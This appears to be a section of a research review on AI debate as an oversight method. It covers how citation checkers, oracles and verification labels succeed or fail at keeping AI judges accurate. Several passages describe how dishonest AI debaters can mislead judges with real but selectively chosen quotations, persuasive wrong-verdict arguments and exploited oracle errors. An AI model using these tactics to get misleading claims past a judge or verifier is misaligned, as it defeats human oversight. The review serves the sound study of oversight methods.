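Checking a citation can establish that the source exists, that it contains the quoted words, that it supports the debater's claim, or that the claim bears on the question. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before, and a debater can get around each check. The table shows how in the street-light debate.

| What the check establishes | What it catches | What can still mislead the judge |
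|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A police survey that never took place | An invented sentence credited to the council's real report |
| The words are in the source | The invented sentence, or "21%" in place of "12%" | The real sentence about residents feeling safer, quoted as proof that the lights deter burglars |
| The source supports the claim | The claim that the report found a deterrent effect | The true claim that residents felt safer, offered as a reason to think burglary fell |
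| The claim bears on the question | The point about residents' feelings | The 12% fall, without the 13% fall on streets with old lamps |

The 12% fall passes all four checks because it is real and relevant. Catching a selective quotation like this requires looking for what the debater left out, which a program that examines only what the debater wrote can't do.

### Whether the source exists

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested automated reference checkers on 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from scientific manuscripts and public databases. They also made 2,500 faulty references by altering genuine ones, for instance by replacing a technical term in the title or inventing the authors. Their own checker searches the web and then scholarly databases, and compares each reference's title, authors and other details with what it finds.

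| Checker | Faulty references caught (altered set / manuscripts) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (altered set / manuscripts) |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% / 95% | 4% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% / 75% | 14% / 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 78% | 0% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 75% | 94% / 26% |
| GPTZero (a commercial tool) | 72% / 72% | 17% / 47% |

A checker that does well on tidy references can still fail on the ones people write. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the altered set but almost half of those from manuscripts. One possible reason is that it didn't always search. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose models don't reliably look things up, even when instructed to.

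CiteAudit did much better, but when fewer references are faulty, a larger share of the ones it flags are false alarms. In the manuscript set, where 14% of references were faulty, a quarter of the flagged references were genuine. If debaters fabricated only 2% of their references and CiteAudit's error rates stayed the same, about 73% of the flagged references would be genuine.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each source a debater cites. If the errors are independent, an honest debater who cites five genuine sources has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. In the earlier example of a penalty for failed checks, an honest debater starts to do better by citing nothing at roughly that point.

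CiteAudit also labels a reference fake if it lists the wrong title or authors for a real publication. This is useful to an editor, but a judge could mistake a debater's slip for a lie. Naboulsi's rule of treating small slips as ordinary errors would be fairer. And because CiteAudit doesn't compare the publication with the debater's claim, a reference with correct details passes even if the publication doesn't support the claim.

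### When every quotation is genuine

A quote checker confirms that the quoted words are in the source. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, studied what can go wrong even when the quotes are real. In their system, ScamCourt, one AI debater argues that a YouTube video promotes a scam and another argues that it doesn't. The judge, also an AI model, sees the debate, the video's text and a sample of its frames.

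A program checks each citation before the judge reads it. It marks a quotation as verified if the quotation is an unbroken excerpt from the part of the video's text that the debater names. It marks a reference to a frame as verified if the frame exists, whatever the debater says the frame shows. The judge's instructions include a warning that a mark "does not mean the advocate's interpretation is correct."

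In one of the test videos, viewers who like, subscribe and comment get a chance to win a $50 gift card. The prosecution called this a typical scam, and the defence called it an ordinary promotion. All 13 citations in the debate passed the check, so the marks gave the judge no reason to prefer either side. The judge correctly chose the defence.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, ScamCourt's judge was 93.4% accurate on 1,324 test videos, compared with 92.7% for the same model trained on the same videos without debates. The difference was larger on 543 harmless videos with suspicious elements, where ScamCourt wrongly flagged about 24 instead of 41. But it also missed about nine more real scams.

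Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmless but suspicious videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.4% | 4.4% |
| Judge trained on debates, but no debate at the time of the verdict | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on the videos without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| No training | 82.3% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the videos. The experiment didn't test debate without the verification marks, so it can't show what the marks contribute. Debate with checked citations was also not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues had six larger, untrained models judge such debates, the models' accuracy changed by −2.2 to +0.2 points compared with judging the video alone.

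Another test measured how easily genuine evidence could mislead a judge. For each video, GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for the wrong verdict using only real quotations and frames, and a small model picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Misleading argument alone | With the other side's argument and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V (9B), untrained | 57.6% | 10.5% |
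| GLM-4.1V, trained without debates | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.1V, trained as ScamCourt's judge | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B), untrained | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained without debates | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained as ScamCourt's judge | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

All of these arguments would have passed a citation check, so one could not have protected the judges. Hearing the other side helped the smaller models a lot, but it did not help Claude Opus 5.5, which the misleading arguments had rarely swayed. The replies came from a model that knew the correct verdict, and the judge could compare both sides with the video. A judge in the street-light debate who didn't have the council's report would have a harder time.

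### A judge with a few questions

A judge who can't read a source might still ask whether it supports a claim. The 2026 experiment on limited verification tested this kind of check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents. The experimenter then generated 106 questions that required debaters to combine several facts, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's.

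Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description but could query an oracle about whether it supported a particular claim. The oracle was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

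Each question had three debates, for a total of 318. The judges decided each debate with an allowance of 0, 1, 2 or 5 questions to the oracle. The larger judge also decided 39 debates with an allowance of 20. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with 95% intervals calculated as if all debates were independent.

| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (0.9 to 4.1) | 18.6% (14.7 to 23.2) |
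| 1 | 8.8% (6.2 to 12.4) | 21.4% (17.2 to 26.2) |
| 2 | 9.4% (6.7 to 13.1) | 26.1% (21.6 to 31.2) |
| 5 | 5.3% (3.4 to 8.4) | 23.0% (18.7 to 27.9) |
| 20 | 0.0% (0.0 to 9.0) | Not tested |

Both judges did worse when they could ask the oracle one, two or five questions than when they could ask none. The larger judge made 6 mistakes without the oracle and 28 when it could ask one question, so at least 22 of its correct verdicts became wrong.

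The intervals are probably too narrow, because three debates on the same question are likely to have the same result. If they always did, the 318 debates would provide only as much information as 106 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. The larger judge's increase would still be 6.9 points with one question and 7.5 points with two, but the intervals would be roughly 1 to 13 and 1 to 14. Its increase with five questions could be chance, and so could all of the smaller judge's increases.

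On the other hand, each judge saw the same transcripts at every allowance from 0 to 5, so the comparisons are more precise than the calculation assumes. How much more depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. It is therefore fairly well established that one or two questions reduced the larger judge's accuracy in these debates. But the debates all concern three invented worlds and use models from one family.

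The dishonest side lost all 39 debates with 20 oracle questions, but this doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none. If its true win rate were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about 12% of the time. If the rate were 1.9%, as it was without the oracle, it would lose all 39 almost half the time. The sample is also narrow, since at three debates per debate question, 39 debates would cover only 13 debate questions.

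### Why the questions did harm

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle and wrongly with it, and found two main causes.

In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The oracle answered "no" instead of the correct "not addressed", which made the honest debater appear to have lied.

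In about 80% of cases with the smaller judge, the oracle answered correctly but the judge drew the wrong conclusion. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes" and took it as proof of that debater's whole argument. In the street-light debate, for example, the judge would confirm that residents felt safer and then decide that the lights had reduced burglary.

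A better oracle would reduce the first problem, because it could split the claim about the penalty into two parts and confirm the payment separately. To avoid the second, the judge should ask a question only if a "yes" and a "no" would lead to different verdicts. The judge also needs to choose its questions independently of the debaters, who benefit from drawing attention to facts that favour them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out a similar risk when one model advises a person, because the model's answers can steer the person's next questions.

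The larger judge was right 98% of the time without help, so the oracle could correct only 6 mistakes but could spoil 312 correct verdicts. A limited check might help more against a debater trained to invent convincing evidence. However, the smaller judge had 59 mistakes to correct and didn't improve either, which suggests that judges would still choose and interpret questions poorly.

### When the judge doesn't believe the check

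The judges in this experiment had no prior beliefs about the fictional worlds, so they had little reason to doubt the oracle. Judges do have beliefs about real questions, and these can override the evidence they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked only whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

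Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge following the instructions should accept candidates that match the wrong answer and reject those that give the true one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by guessing, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected candidates that plainly matched the wrong reference. With more plausible replacements, its accuracy was 77.1%.

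With random replacements, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The accuracy of a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell by 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Larger models were not reliably better, but the best recent models may be much less affected.

The judges' beliefs seem to explain most of the failures. Accuracy barely changed when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, and it fell less on questions about facts that change quickly. Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop on science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it slightly with plausible ones.

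A judge may disregard a quote checker or oracle when its result contradicts what the judge believes. For example, a judge who is sure that street lights deter burglars may disregard a verified quotation that contradicts this. Deferring to every check can also reduce accuracy. In the limited-verification experiment, the larger judge lost accuracy partly because it accepted incorrect results from the oracle. The judge should defer more when the checker is more reliable than the judge's memory on that kind of fact, but most debate experiments don't measure the checker's error rate.

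### Writing down the evidence before choosing

The order in which a judge works may also matter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposed a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each answer, quoting the passages that support them, without choosing a winner. It can't change these notes once it has written them. It then scores each answer from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking.

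Tapwal and colleagues tested this procedure on five small models that compared summaries of documents. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they differed little in substance. With labels hidden, judges using the procedure called the two summaries equal in 82% to 94% of cases, while judges who chose directly almost never did.

The researchers also showed judges false labels about who had written each summary and then revealed the true ones. This changed 76% to 85% of direct verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% of verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone moved up to 11% of direct verdicts towards it, but at most 2% under the procedure. Simply telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made them more susceptible to confident wording.

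Correct labels shifted direct verdicts in the expected direction, but swapped labels hardly shifted them at all. If judges were simply following the labels, swapping them should have reversed the shift. Some of the apparent effect may therefore have another cause, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

In a debate, the judge could write notes on the arguments before seeing any verification marks or the reputation of the sources. This might stop a "verified" label from affecting how the judge sees everything else. But the judges in the experiment had the document that the summaries described. When a debater cites the police survey, the judge can quote only the debater's words, and recording them in the notes doesn't make them more reliable. The procedure also produces many ties, which makes it less useful when the judge has to pick a side.

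### Claims without a label

Labels on some claims can change how people see the unlabeled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. Half saw no labels. For the other half, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed the story.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average accuracy rating of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating of headlines without a notice rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The increase was about a third as large as the reduction. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing notice meant, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

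The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people and a bold "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants who saw the stamps were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the group that saw no stamps. But they were willing to share 36.2% of the false headlines left unstamped, even though the instructions explained that unstamped headlines might not have been checked.

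Trusting headlines without a stamp more is partly justified. Each participant in this group saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and 12 of the false ones had a stamp. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 80% were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. But participants also gave this extra trust to the four false headlines without a stamp.

Pennycook and colleagues predicted from a Bayesian model that the effect would disappear if fact-checkers also labelled headlines they had found to be true, because a missing label would then mean only that nobody had checked the headline. For a third group, they stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels at all.

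Khan and colleagues' checker marks every tagged quotation but no claims in ordinary prose. If it marks debater A's quotation from the council's report as inaccurate and leaves a claim about the police survey unmarked, the judge may assume that the survey claim passed the check. Labelling such claims "not checked" might prevent this.

Warning labels reduce belief in the claims they mark. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that warnings cut belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, and by 12.9% even among people with no trust in fact-checkers. But labels can also reduce belief in true claims. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), general warnings about false news made people doubt true news as well, while labels on specific items were more effective against false news. *That's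 another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which malicious false labels made authentic content less credible. A debater who could trigger false warnings about an opponent's sources would benefit in the same way.

### Ignore, challenge or penalise

A debate's rules must specify what happens when a citation fails a check or when nobody can check it. The judge could ignore all unverified evidence, the opponent could challenge it, or a debater could lose for citing evidence that fails a check.

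If the judge ignores unverified evidence, debaters gain nothing by inventing sources, but the judge also loses real evidence that the checker can't reach. In the earlier example, the honest side has a real source on 60% of questions and the dishonest side never does. Suppose the checker never passes a fabrication, and the judge backs the side with a verified source and guesses at random when neither side has one. The judge's accuracy is then 80% if the checker can confirm every real source, but 65% if it can confirm only half of them. Ignoring unverified evidence therefore works best when the checker has nearly all the relevant documents, as it does for debates about a short story.

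A challenge rule relies on the opponent to know which claims need checking. In theoretical work on debate with cross-examination, which Holland and colleagues build on, the judge checks a claim only if the opponent disputes it, and whoever is right about that claim wins. This could prevent the smaller judge's typical mistake in the limited-verification experiment, which was checking claims that were true but irrelevant, because an honest opponent wouldn't dispute them.

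But a dishonest opponent can also choose what to challenge. It would target phrases in the honest debater's argument that the oracle might reject, such as "without dispute". A challenge rule could then make the larger judge's typical mistake more common, unless the oracle could distinguish a missing detail from a false claim.

Challenging one claim at a time also misses a pattern of small distortions. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can slant many claims, each by too little to lose a challenge, and convey a growing amount of information to the judge. They propose comparing the debater's claims with independent estimates over several rounds, which catches persistent slanting but requires more checking.

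A challenge that leads only to a denial may have little effect. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* found, in an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, that short corrections by other users reduced belief in false claims only slightly, and often not significantly. B's statement that the police survey doesn't exist is a correction of this kind. It becomes much stronger if A must then produce the survey, as the rules of American policy debate require.

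A debater whose fabrication is caught does worse than one who said nothing if the rules penalize fabrication or let a challenge decide the debate. Under either rule, a false alarm can lead to a wrong verdict. Penalties would be safest for failures that a program can establish with few errors, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in a document the checker holds. Whether a source supports a claim is a matter of interpretation, and an oracle that can't handle "without dispute" shouldn't decide a debate automatically. Tournament rules similarly distinguish invented evidence from weak evidence.

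The three rules differ in how far researchers have tested them in AI debates.

| Rule | Evidence from AI debates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unverified evidence | Khan and colleagues changed the marks on genuine quotations, and the judge followed them once its instructions were explicit | Invented quotations, with and without marks |
| Let the opponent challenge it | Replies helped smaller judges in ScamCourt, and a rebuttal helped a weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments | A challenge that triggers a check of a source the judge can't see |
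| Penalise failed checks | Kenton and colleagues penalised critics for exceeding a word limit, not for inventing sources | Any test with citations |

Kenton and colleagues' instruction to reject unproved outside results is a strict form of the first rule, but they did not measure its effect separately.

The set-up of the limited-verification experiment would suit a direct comparison of rules for using the oracle. The same debaters could argue about the same fictional worlds while the experimenter varied who chose the question to the oracle and whether a "no" meant losing the debate. As in a test of verification marks, the debaters would need to know the rule in advance, and some would have to be willing to lie. The experimenter should also check every oracle answer against the text, so that the oracle's errors aren't mistaken for failures of the rule.
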